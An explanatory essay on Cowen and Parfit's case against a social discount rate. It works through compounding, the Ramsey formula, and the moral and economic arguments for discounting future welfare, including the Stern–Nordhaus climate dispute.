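# Cowen and Parfit's "Against the Social Discount Rate" and the weight of future welfare

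## What a social discount rate is and what the essay rejects

A social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government or analyst lowers the weight of future costs and benefits. Public bodies use one in cost-benefit analysis because the costs of a dam, a nuclear waste store or a cut in carbon emissions mostly fall now, while the benefits arrive over decades or centuries. The choice of rate can determine whether a project goes ahead. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply about how much to spend to slow climate change. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, attributes almost all of that disagreement to their discount rates, which were 1.4 percent a year for Stern and 5 percent for Nordhaus.

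In *Against the social discount rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued that costs and benefits should not count for less merely because they come later. In one of their examples, a person who has just turned twenty-one learns that they have a fatal cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening, some two thousand years ago. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a pleasure enjoyed then would outweigh a loss now that was 400 million times as large, so applying the rate could justify the dessert despite the death it caused.

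### How compounding works

Figures of this size come from compounding. Each year's reduction applies to whatever weight the previous years have left, so at a rate r a benefit t years away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + r)^t of its weight. Turned round, (1 + r)^t is the number of benefits at that distance that it takes to equal one today. Cowen and Parfit tabulate this number for several rates. Rounded, the figures for one century and for five are:

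| Discount rate | Benefits in 100 years equal to one today | Benefits in 500 years equal to one today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion |
| 10% | 13,800 | 500 billion billion |

Cowen and Parfit also calculate how long it takes for one present life to outweigh a million future lives. At a discount rate of 1 percent it takes nearly 1,400 years, and at 10 percent it takes 145. A lower rate delays the result, but any positive rate, held constant for long enough, makes one life now count for more than the lives of everyone on earth at the later date.

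Officials have used rates like these. In the lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) notes that 10 percent was United States policy for twenty years, until a 1992 revision lowered it to 7. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reported serious proposals to apply a discount rate to future deaths from nuclear waste, and pointed out that at 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. That is correct, and the true ratio is well above a billion. But elsewhere in the book Parfit makes the same claim about deaths in 400 years, when the ratio is only about 300 million. Parfit's papers of the early 1980s also say that a 10 percent rate shrinks effects more than tenfold over twenty years, when the factor is between six and seven. These errors don't affect the argument, but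 the table in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992) is a safer source for the numbers.

A defender of discounting might answer the Cleopatra example by discounting only future welfare and giving past welfare full weight. Greaves explains that this rule leads to foreseeable regret. For example, an official in 1900 who discounts welfare at 3 percent would save one life in 1950 rather than two in 2000, because the extra fifty years divide the weight of the later lives by more than four. An official in 2000 who follows the same rule gives both dates full weight and regrets the choice, although nobody has learned anything new since. Greaves considers this a milder fault than making a plan one already expects to abandon halfway, and the objection may not persuade someone who is content for each generation to judge from its own point in time.

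### Discounting money and discounting welfare

None of this makes it wrong to discount money. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, argues that much of the disagreement between economists and philosophers is a misunderstanding. Economists typically discount commodities, meaning goods that people buy and sell, whereas philosophers usually have well-being in mind. A person can consistently discount commodities and refuse to discount well-being. Parfit made a similar distinction in 1984. He did not object to a discount rate on sums of money that allows for inflation, but he rejected one on benefits and losses "measured at the size that they will have when they occur".

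The usual tool for keeping the two apart is the Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote a founding paper on saving in 1928. Suppose a project takes k units of consumption from people now and gives one unit to people t years later. The loss in welfare is k times what a unit is worth to people at today's standard of living. The gain is what a unit is worth to people at the later standard, multiplied by whatever weight the analyst gives to later welfare as such. If consumption per head grows at a rate g, the worth of an extra unit falls by about ηg a year, where η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When η is 1, for instance, doubling a person's consumption halves what one more unit does for them. Pure time preference, written δ (delta), takes off a further slice only because the welfare comes later.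 The value of k at which gain and loss balance therefore shrinks each year at the rate

r = δ + ηg

which is the discount rate on consumption.

If δ is zero, so that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and η = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, the formula gives r = 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 percent. Over a century, people become about seven times richer, and an extra dollar then does roughly a twentieth of the good it does today, which is close to the factor of 19 in the table. So someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount money at 3 percent, and would have to use a negative rate if they expected people to grow poorer. Arrow uses the same values for η and g, adds a tentative 1 percent for δ, and reaches about 4 percent. Three quarters of that rate has nothing to do with caring less about later people. The remaining 1 percent still matters a great deal over long periods, since over 500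 years it divides the weight of a person's welfare by 145.

Cowen and Parfit do not use the formula, but in its terms they reject a positive δ and any practice that has the same effect. One such practice is to derive a 3 percent rate with δ at zero, as in the worked case, and then apply it to a count of deaths. That rate rests on the fact that richer people gain less from an extra dollar. Richer people do not suffer less from a broken leg or lose less by dying at twenty-one, so applying the rate to deaths reintroduces pure time preference.

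The risk is greater when the rate comes from a market, because a market interest rate is a single number that doesn't separate the part due to growth from the part due to impatience. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, identify two dominant approaches to choosing a social discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on the ethics of weighing people at different times.

### Whose future is at issue

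Cowen and Parfit argue against intergenerational discounting, which gives less weight to the welfare of later people. In their first note, they do not challenge a person's discounting of their own future. Parfit had gone further eight years earlier in *Reasons and Persons*, where he held that great imprudence is open to moral criticism, so a discount rate would raise a moral question even if a policy affected only the people who voted for it. Readers who think people may be as impatient as they like with their own lives can still accept the 1992 argument, because it does not rely on that claim.

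The boundary is not sharp, because generations overlap. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies a 3 percent rate of pure time preference to generations 25 years apart. At that rate, the lifetime welfare of people aged fifty or more counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, though all three generations may be alive at once. A policy that discounts later people's welfare therefore ranks the present population by date of birth. This helps Cowen and Parfit's case, since few people would openly defend such a ranking.

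Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, finds that giving more weight to future generations has an awkward consequence. Under standard assumptions, deciding how to discount their consumption is equivalent to deciding how to treat different age groups, and "caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly". Suppose a planner gives every lifetime equal weight, whenever it begins, but respects each person's own impatience within their life. Everyone's consumption at seventy then counts for less than their consumption at thirty, so in any given year the planner favours thirty-year-olds over seventy-year-olds, by a factor of about one and a half if people discount their own futures at 1 percent. Someone who follows Cowen and Parfit on later generations, and also builds individual impatience into public policy, has to accept this preference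 for the young or explain it away.

### Where the essay came from

Economists had condemned pure time preference for decades, and Arrow collects the best-known criticisms. Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination, and Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". But Ramsey once told a group of Cambridge friends that the world would cool and everything die, but that this was a long way off and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers largely agree in rejecting any pure time preference. He suspects that they agree partly because they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend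 on who is acting.

Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod left only short judgments on discounting, whereas Parfit examined the reasons people gave for it one at a time, in three publications before the essay with Cowen. *An attack on the social discount rate* (Parfit 1981) is a four-page abridgement of a working paper. The fuller text, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, appeared in MacLean and Brown's collection *Energy and the Future* (1983), and a revised version became Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). All three versions answer the same six arguments, which appeal to democracy, probability, opportunity costs (what a resource would have yielded in its best alternative use), the greater wealth of our successors, excessive sacrifice, and special relations such as kinship. The 1992 essay mainly adds a longer treatment of the economic arguments, which concern returns on capital and impatience.

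According to the argument from democracy, if most citizens care less about the further future, a democratic government should follow them, and it would be paternalistic or authoritarian if it did not. Parfit separates the question of whether a community is morally justified in caring less about remote effects from the question of whether its government should overrule a majority that thinks so. A belief in democracy answers only the second question. If a majority voted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it killed, the vote would not show that it was right not to care. Cowen and Parfit's other arguments concern the first question, so they are addressed to voters as much as to the government. A government could accept all of them and still think itself bound by a vote that went the other way.

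### Distance in time and distance in space

The argument depends on a comparison between distance in time and distance in space. Parfit imagines shooting an arrow into a distant wood, where it wounds somebody. If the archer should have known that a person might be there, the shot was grossly negligent, even though the victim was far away and nobody could have known who it would be. Parfit argues that, likewise, if someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the delay is no excuse.

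Distance in space is correlated with things that matter morally. People often live in the same building as the family to whom they owe most, and nearer to most of their fellow citizens than to most foreigners. Yet nobody proposes to care less about the more distant effects of an act "at some rate of n percent per yard", as Cowen and Parfit put it. Such a rate would be absurd because it compounds. At a hundredth of one percent per yard, a stranger a hundred miles away would count for about one forty-millionth as much as a stranger at the door. Obligations to family and compatriots are real, but they do not decline at a constant rate with distance, so a discount rate per yard would get nearly every case wrong.

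Parfit acknowledges a limit to the analogy. People's actions now can affect who will live later, and how many, while shooting an arrow into the wood does not affect who is there. This difference makes it harder to say who suffers from a bad policy, but it does not support giving future welfare a weight that falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Cowen and Parfit treat distance in time as they treat distance in space. It roughly correlates with facts that matter, such as uncertainty and rising wealth, and they want analysts to state each of those facts separately and judge it on its merits. A discount rate misrepresents what its users believe, because someone who thinks a remote harm is unlikely ends up claiming that it would be unimportant if it happened. The more serious, practical fault is that the rate still shrinks a remote harm even when the correlation fails, as when the harm is quite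 probable or its victims will be poor. Parfit allowed in 1984 that a discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb and can be a convenient way to do the sums. For any important decision, he wanted economists to set out the costs and benefits expected at each date without a discount rate, and only then state each reason for caring less about some of them.

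## Moral arguments for discounting: probability, wealth, kinship and sacrifice

### Democracy and future wealth

Cowen and Parfit answer the argument from democracy by saying that what a majority wants does not settle what is right. That answer leaves open what most people actually want. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) re-examines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64 percent of respondents thought a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year.

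People who expect later generations to be better off can argue that an extra dollar is worth less to the rich. They can also appeal to equality, since on some views even an equally large benefit matters less when it goes to someone who already has a good life. This could apply to preventing a broken leg as well as to money. Parfit replies that both reasons concern how well off people are, not when they live, and that neither applies if later people turn out poorer. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, point out that unchecked climate change could make later people poorer, in which case future consumption should count for more than present consumption. An analyst who fixes one growth rate for centuries ahead would miss this. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*,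 concludes that a discount rate is unhelpful and misleading over such long and uncertain periods.

### Probability and extinction risk

Many people think remote effects should be discounted because they are often less likely to happen. Parfit considers deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year counts as much as about 300 million deaths in 400 years. Parfit gave the figure as a billion, which would take about 425 years, but his argument works with either number. People may well invent a countermeasure or a cure within 400 years. Someone very optimistic might think a leak in 400 years hundreds of millions of times less likely to kill than a leak next year, and would then have good reason not to worry about it. A discount rate on deaths misstates this belief, because it implies that later deaths matter less, rather than that they are less likely.

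Parfit also points out that some predictions are more likely to be true of the distant future than of the near future. A steel waste canister, for instance, is more likely to have rusted through in a thousand years than in ten. An analyst who discounts for time would give a leak the least weight in the centuries when it is most probable.

The risk of human extinction does behave roughly as a discount rate requires. If humanity has the same small chance h of dying out each year, the chance that it still exists after t years is (1 − h)^t, which shrinks by a fixed percentage annually. Stern rejected pure time preference but kept δ at 0.1 percent a year to represent this risk. That rate is so small that one death next year counts the same as only about one and a half deaths in 400 years.

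Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends Stern's idea to any event that would make the choice of policy irrelevant. The event must be equally likely, and its aftermath equally good or bad, under every policy. For a climate model, an asteroid that kills everyone meets both conditions, because cutting emissions changes neither its probability nor what follows it. A plague with no link to the climate does not qualify, because the number of victims depends on population size, which earlier policies may have changed.

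When an analyst compares the expected value of two policies, qualifying events, such as extinction, add the same amount to each side and cancel out. This leaves the difference the policies make if no such event has happened, multiplied by the probability that none has. That probability falls over time, and a discount rate is a compact way to express the fall. The analyst doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be, which Mintz-Woo counts as an advantage over listing every outcome with its own probability and value.

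Mintz-Woo's sample discount rate for climate policy is 0.12 percent a year. Extinction accounts for 0.1 of this, following Stern, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 10 percent by 2100. The possibility that people leave Earth for other planets adds 0.01, as does the possibility that they stay but live shielded from the climate, perhaps under domes. Both figures rest on a guess that each outcome has about a 1 percent chance by 2100. Mintz-Woo offers these numbers tentatively. The upper end of the range for extinction, 0.42 percent a year, is meant to match even odds of extinction by 2100, but even odds over a century would need about 0.7 percent.

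Mintz-Woo presents this argument as a reply to Cowen and Parfit, who warn against discounting for time instead of probability, but it mostly follows their advice. Mintz-Woo agrees that a future person's welfare is worth as much as a present person's, and compares a policy's promised benefits to a coin toss that pays £10 or nothing. The toss is worth £5 beforehand, although nobody will receive £5. Cowen and Parfit could likewise value an unlikely death by its probability. A rate based on risk also avoids the foreseeable regret of the official in 1900 who discounts lives in 2000, because the official in 2000 has learned that humanity survived the century.

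The remaining dispute is about method, and Cowen and Parfit have the stronger case for very long periods. A constant rate is accurate only while the yearly risk stays constant and the policy does not affect it. Mintz-Woo accepts that no real policy meets these conditions exactly, and only tentatively extends the rate beyond the next century, but a century is too short a period for nuclear waste. A rate that treats the risk of extinction as fixed also cannot help assess a policy meant to reduce that risk.

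### Kinship and nearness in time

Most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and something extra, though less, to their grandchildren. A government might therefore discount the welfare of each successive generation on its citizens' behalf. Parfit allows that this could support a new kind of discount rate, based on kinship, but he objects to using it to justify a standard one. A kinship discount should level off. Effects on children may matter more than effects on grandchildren, but it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth. The discount also should not cover grave harms. If the United States resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expected the fallout to kill several people, it could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean by saying that the victims would then be foreigners. Parfit suggests that we should view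 harms to remote successors the same way. Cowen and Parfit repeat both objections in 1992.

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, answers each of these objections. He denies that special relations stop mattering when the harm is grave. Many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is the bystander's own child. He adds that large policies change which people will exist, a difficulty Parfit named the Non-Identity Problem. On some accounts of harm, a policy cannot harm people who would never have existed without it, so a special rule against inflicting harm would protect few people in the distant future. The trolley case is the more persuasive reply, but it only partly answers Parfit's example, because a parent's extra reason not to kill their own child doesn't imply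 that anyone's reason not to kill a stranger is weak.

Mogensen agrees with Parfit that the discount for kinship must level off. Kinship adds to the basic concern that people owe to everyone, and that concern remains once the extra is gone, so δ must fall towards zero for more distant generations. Economists usually avoid a falling rate because it leads later decision-makers to overturn earlier plans even when they have learned nothing new. Mogensen replies that consistency is a reasonable demand on one person but not on successive generations, which consist of different people with different loyalties. If he is right, a declining rate is defensible, though the constant rate that Parfit attacked still is not.

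The basic concern we owe strangers also limits how steep the discount can be. Nobody should value one person alive now above some number of remote descendants unless they would also value that person above the same number of living strangers. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, one person now counts as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now. Mogensen thinks that valuing one person as much as 1,710 living strangers would require "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that, apart from discounting for the risk of extinction, the weight on a future person's welfare should never drop below 1/500.

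Kinship also gives nobody a reason to favour strangers born earlier over strangers born later. Suppose a rich country must choose between cutting its emissions, which would mostly help people in poor countries later, and paying for clinics and clean water in those countries now. Most of its citizens have no family ties to either group, so their δ should be zero here. A rate based on kinship would also vary from person to person, depending on whose descendants were at stake, whereas economists apply a single rate to everyone.

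Mogensen tries to overcome these limits by considering humanity as a whole. He imagines two parents, strangers to each other, who can save two of three drowning people, but only if they work together. Two of the three are their children, one each, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither parent has a reason of their own to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have special reason to care about the next generation, and less reason to care about each one after it. For a decision made by the whole world, such as a climate treaty, no future people would then be strangers, and one discount rate could apply to them all.

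The ceiling set by living strangers still applies. It may seem to disappear if all living people belong to the group, but Mogensen accepts that this is a moral accident, since there could have been humans on other planets. He also leaves open how the group comes to have such reasons. A parent's reason comes from being the parent of a particular child, and humanity is nobody's parent. Even if that problem can be solved, he thinks people are required to show far less partiality than they are allowed to show, so a government that discounted only slightly would do nothing wrong.

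Lloyd makes a bolder claim, that nearness in time itself strengthens the duty to save people, whoever they are. Lloyd imagines a person in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked would save the 5,000, and a discount rate of less than 0.3 percent a year is enough to produce that answer. Lloyd explains this by arguing that people who live close together in time can influence nearly all the same future events, and that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. This tie seems weak, and Mogensen thinks a similar bond, between people who live through the same historical moment, is far too weak to matter for policy. Lloyd, too, holds that the weight given to future lives must level off above zero, because otherwise one life today would outweigh a billion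 lives at some distance in time. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that moral concern should decline with time, partly because of special duties and equality.

### Excessive sacrifice

If later people count equally and there are very many of them, the present generation may have to give up a great deal for their sake. Arrow put a figure on this with a simple growth model. Each unit of capital yields α units of output a year, and people either consume the output or add it to capital. On the best plan, the return on capital equals the discount rate on consumption, which is ηg when δ is zero. Consumption should therefore grow at the rate g = α/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and this takes a share g/α of each year's income, so that

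optimal savings share = g/α = 1/η

however productive capital is (Arrow writes θ for η). The estimates that Arrow cites put η at 1.5 or less, so every generation would have to save at least two thirds of its income. He found this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He accepted that equal treatment of generations was a reasonable ethical requirement, but concluded that δ must be positive, and tentatively set it at about 1 percent.

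With a positive δ, the same reasoning gives a savings share of (α − δ)/(ηα). If capital returns 5 percent a year, a δ of 1 percent lowers the share from 67 to 53 percent, which is still far more than most people would think reasonable. To lower it to 20 percent, δ would have to be 3.5 percent. Mogensen notes that a higher η or different assumptions about technical progress can also avoid extreme savings. At η = 3, for example, the share is one third even when δ is zero. The model is therefore weak evidence for a δ of 1 percent.

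Arrow also relied on a more abstract argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who looked for a way to rank every possible stream of consumption in a world that lasts forever. The ranking had to meet two conditions. A stream that is better than another at some time and never worse must rank higher, and very small changes in a stream must not cause jumps in the ranking. Koopmans found that any such ranking must favour earlier benefits over later ones. Arrow illustrates the problem with an investment that only the first generation can make. For each unit it gives up, every later generation receives a small benefit, forever. Without discounting, the total gain is infinite, however small each benefit, while the loss is finite. So whatever the first generation has given up, it ought to give up more, until almost nothing is left.

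Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that humanity will not last forever. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and an asteroid or a supervolcano could end human life sooner. They therefore multiply each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and there is a limit to how good or bad a life can be, the sum of this weighted welfare is finite and a complete ranking is possible. In that ranking, everyone who comes to exist counts equally. They also point out that Koopmans was first thinking of a single consumer's impatience, and that his co-author Peter Diamond argued against using such results to decide how future generations should count.

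This is a good answer to Koopmans, but it barely reduces the sacrifice that troubled Arrow. If δ is 0.1 percent, to allow for extinction, and capital again returns 5 percent, the savings share falls only from 67 percent to 65 percent. Chichilnisky and colleagues answer Arrow's worry separately. They point out that clean energy has become much cheaper, so protecting the climate may cost far less than people feared in the 1990s. That may be true of climate change, but other long-term projects could still be expensive.

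Cowen and Parfit respond that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly. People who object to saving two thirds of their income believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, not that later benefits steadily lose importance. Parfit shows the difference with a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe in the nearer future and a major one further off, where either would require the same sacrifice from people now. Since preventing the major one requires no extra sacrifice, an objection to excessive sacrifice is no reason to let it happen. A discount rate can still favour preventing the minor one. At Arrow's 1 percent, preventing 1,000 deaths fifty years from now would take priority over preventing 100,000 deaths five centuries after that, although this would not reduce the present generation's sacrifice.

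Arrow comes close to conceding this at the end of his lecture. He draws on the work of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which Parfit had pointed him to, and argues that people need not fully comply with an impartial morality. On this agent-relative view, each generation gives extra weight to its own welfare and treats all later generations alike. If both catastrophes fell after its own time, it would prevent the major one, as Cowen and Parfit recommend.

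Arrow gets a constant discount rate only by adding the assumption that no generation controls the next. Each generation decides how much to save, expecting its heirs to favour themselves in turn. The outcome is roughly what it would be if they all discounted at a constant rate, though none of them does. Arrow treats this result as a foundation for a positive δ, but it is a prediction about how generations will save, not a reason to think that later welfare matters less. The argument also assumes that heirs can reverse what they inherit, for example by consuming the capital, but they cannot reverse a major catastrophe or the escape of radiation.

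A stated limit on sacrifice would be hard for officials to apply, because Parfit speaks only of "certain kinds of sacrifice" and gives them nothing to calculate, whereas a discount rate gives them a number. A limit also does not settle who should benefit from what the present generation gives up. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of helping people who are badly off now. People in extreme poverty could then lose out to future generations within whatever budget the limit allowed. Discounting for kinship would not reliably protect them either, because even at a weight of 1/500 each, enough future people would outweigh everyone alive today.

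## Economic arguments for discounting: returns on capital and impatience

### Returns on capital

Money that arrives early can earn a return. At 5 percent a year, $100 invested now becomes $265 in twenty years, so a person offered $100 now or $200 in twenty years should take the $100, even if they don't want to spend it until then. Delay therefore has an opportunity cost, and many economists treat this as a reason for a social discount rate. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) describes the typical project as something like a dam or a new bus line, where the market rate of interest represents what the money could have earned elsewhere.

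Parfit answers that only some benefits can earn a return. If a government builds an airport over beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the loss in fifty years counts for less than a tenth as much as the loss next year. But nobody could have invested next year's enjoyment of the countryside to get more of it later, so opportunity cost gives no reason to discount the later losses.

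An economist might reply that the airport's profits can earn a return even if the view cannot. If someone reinvests those profits for fifty years on behalf of the people who lose the view, comparing the accumulated sum with their loss gives the same answer as comparing the original profits with the discounted loss. If the owners spend the profits as they arrive, there is no accumulated sum to compare with the loss.

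Parfit makes the same point about compensation. Suppose a policy may cause genetic deformities, and $100,000 would adequately compensate each affected child. If money earns 5 percent a year, the government must set aside almost the whole sum now for a child born next year, but only about $38,000 for a child born in twenty years. This is a good reason to worry less about the cost of compensating the later child. It doesn't apply if the government will never pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. An official who has already included this reason in a discount rate may not notice when it no longer applies.

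Cowen and Parfit also argue that "can be transformed into" does not imply "is as good as". A frog that can turn into a prince may be worth having for that reason, but it is not as good as a prince if it stays a frog. Likewise, people could invest a small sum today to get a large one later, but a small benefit today is not as good as a large one later unless somebody makes the investment.

Cowen and Parfit's remaining answer, which is less secure, is that the return on capital depends on how much a society saves, because each extra unit of investment usually adds less output than the one before. A positive return may therefore show only that people have saved too little. Cowen and Parfit conclude that a society with a zero discount rate should invest until the marginal product of capital (the extra output from one more unit of investment) falls to zero.

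A zero discount rate on consumption implies that society should keep investing until the return on capital falls to zero, but a zero rate on welfare does not imply this if people are growing richer. With consumption growing by 2 percent a year and η at 1.5, the Ramsey formula still gives a 3 percent discount rate on consumption, so a society that gives all welfare equal weight should stop investing when the return falls to 3 percent. It should continue until the return reaches zero only if the economy has stopped growing. Confusing the two rates therefore makes equal weight look more demanding than it is in a growing economy.

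Cowen (2001) gives a better version of the argument in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*. If people were not impatient and consumption were worth the same at every date, investors would bid up the price of capital goods until it equalled the value of what the goods produce, leaving no return. The productivity of capital is therefore not an independent reason for discounting. It matters because it makes people richer over time, so extra consumption is worth less to them later.

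Cowen adds that this reason applies only to small changes. He imagines a bottle of wine that its owner can sell now or keep for a richer future, when people will already have plenty of wine. Trade between the two dates sets a price for one more bottle at each. These prices don't measure the value of everything a person has, just as a man lost in the desert would pay more than others for a glass of water although his life may be worth no more than theirs. Nuclear waste and climate change can take people's lives or health, so a price for marginal consumption is the wrong measure of those losses. Cowen gives the same answer to the argument from transitivity that if money can always buy safety, anyone who discounts money must discount lives at the same rate.

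Even an analyst who measures safety in money should not assign the same price to a life at every date. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life valued at $4 million a century from now is worth about $208,000 today. But Cowen expects richer people to pay more to avoid a risk of death. If the $4 million grows by 2 percent a year over that century, the present figure is about $1.5 million, and if it grows faster than the discount rate, later lives count for more than present ones. Few people would say that a life matters more because the person is rich, but the calculation shows that willingness to pay gives no general support for a steady fall in the value of lives.

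### Impatience

Most people would rather have a pleasure soon than wait for it. Economists often build this preference into their account of a person's welfare, and some extend it to social policy. Someone who chooses a smaller pleasure now over a larger one later bears the loss themselves, but Cowen and Parfit argue that impatience cannot justify that choice when the later pleasure would have gone to someone else.

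People who do not yet exist are not waiting, a point Cowen calls the "No Waiting Argument". It makes sense to prefer an ice cream today to one tomorrow, but it is odd to say that a person alive now is worse off than a medieval peasant for having waited longer to be born.

A government could therefore try to discount for impatience within each person's life, but not between lives. Cowen and Parfit consider this approach in note 15 of their essay. Suppose somebody alive today will receive a benefit in twenty years, and somebody born thirty-five years from now will receive an equal benefit in fifty years. The government discounts the earlier benefit for twenty years but the later one for only fifteen, since its recipient does not wait before being born. At a rate of 3 percent, the later benefit counts for 16 percent more than the earlier one.

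That result is surprising but not contradictory. Cowen's 2001 manuscript describes a worse problem. Suppose that in 2000 a government must choose between a nuclear waste programme, which will give 100 units of welfare in 2020 to somebody born in 2010, and old-age insurance, which will give 110 units in 2020 to somebody already alive. The government discounts the 100 units for ten years and the 110 for twenty. At 3 percent they come to 74 and 61, so it chooses the waste programme. A week before the benefits arrive, both people are alive and the same short delay applies to each, so the government would regret its choice and prefer the insurance, as it could have foreseen in 2000.

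It could escape the inconsistency by discounting every benefit from the recipient's birth, so that the comparison never changes. But then it would favour the young over the old whenever it compared people alive at the same time, which is the consequence Eden identified. Cowen prefers to set both rates at zero. He argues that people who choose earlier goods may get more from them at that point in their lives, and that economists need not also assume a preference for early welfare as such. Choices alone cannot settle whether he is right, and he claims only a presumption in favour of his view.

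In *Equity between overlapping generations*, the economist John Quiggin draws a stronger conclusion from the overlap between generations. His proof assumes that a policymaker gives equal weight to everyone alive at any one time. Somebody born in 1950 must then count the same as somebody born in 2020, because their lives overlap, and the person born in 2020 must count the same as somebody born in 2090. If rankings are transitive, the people born in 1950 and 2090 also count equally, even though their lives don't overlap. The same reasoning extends to any later generation, so the rate of pure time preference must be zero.

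The proof also assumes that a change that benefits someone and harms no one is an improvement, and that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to it. A supporter of discounting could accept all this but deny that contemporaries count equally. They would then have to rank living people by date of birth.

The size of parents' bequests doesn't show how much their children's welfare matters, and it shows even less about what parents owe to other people's descendants. Parents who could leave more to their children often spend the money instead, and an economist might infer from this how much less they value their children's consumption. But their spending shows only how much they are willing to give up.

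### Cowen's proof

Cowen's companion essay in the same 1992 volume, *Consequentialism Implies a Zero Rate of Intergenerational Discount*, argues for equal weight without appealing to overlapping lives. He imagines moving a person from one era to another and back. The reasoning can be set out with two people, Ann and Ben, and five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann's lifetime welfare | Ben's lifetime welfare |
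|---|---|---|
| A | 60, living now | 40, living in 500 years |
| B | 60, living now | 40, living now |
| C | 40, living now | 60, living now |
| D | 40, living now | 60, living in 500 years |
| E | 40, living now | 61, living in 500 years |

This version needs four axioms. The first is that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. B differs from A only in moving Ben to the present, so B is as good as A. The second is that it does not matter which of two contemporaries has the better life, so C is as good as B. D moves Ben back, so by the first axiom it is as good as C. The third is that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, so E is better than D. The fourth is transitivity, so E is better than A.

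In E, Ben has 21 units more than in A and Ann has 20 fewer. A gain of 21 units five centuries from now therefore outweighs a loss of 20 today. Even at a discount rate of 1 percent, the loss would count for more.

The proof requires only that a person's birth could possibly be moved by 500 years, and a frozen embryo that doctors could implant now or decades later comes close to an example. This answers an objection one might draw from Parfit's own view that who exists depends on when conception takes place, namely that nobody could have been born 500 years earlier and still been the same person.

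A defender of partiality would reject the axiom that allows Ben to move. If people have special reason to care about those who live near them in time, bringing Ben into the present gives them a new reason to care about him, even though his life goes no better. Mogensen could also accept that the proof shows which outcomes are better but deny that people must always bring about the better one, because the reasons he appeals to depend on who is acting. This reply is more plausible because it doesn't require him to think that Ben's life has less value in the future. It also means that the proof works only against consequentialists, who think that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is.

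### The market-based reply

Many economists think these arguments do not address the practical question. In *Intertemporal Equity, Discounting, and Economic Efficiency*, a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Arrow, Cline and colleagues (1996) distinguished two approaches to setting the discount rate. The "prescriptive" approach builds the rate from ethical principles, while the "descriptive" approach begins with the returns people actually earn on investments.

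The case for the descriptive approach rests largely on what later people would want. Suppose a public project returns 3 percent a year and takes money from private investment that returns 5 percent. Over fifty years, £100 in the project grows to £438; left in private investment, it would have grown to £1,147. A government that chose the project because it cared about later generations would leave them with less than half of what they could have had. This objection does not depend on valuing later people less, and it is strongest against those who care most about them.

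Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, used it against Stern. He also objected that Stern judged policy from the standpoint of a world planner instead of using the rates people reveal in their saving. To show what Stern's assumptions imply, he imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year, forever, starting about two centuries from now. On those assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56 percent of one year's world consumption to remove it.

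Stern set η at 1, so losing a given share of consumption does equal harm to rich and poor, and growth does not affect the result. With δ at 0.1 percent, all the years after the first two centuries together count as much as about 820 present years. Losing a thousandth of consumption in each adds up to about 82 percent of a year's consumption. Because one large loss does more harm than many small ones with the same total, a single cut of 56 percent in one year's consumption does the same harm. With δ at 1.5 percent, the justified payment would be about a third of 1 percent of a year's consumption.

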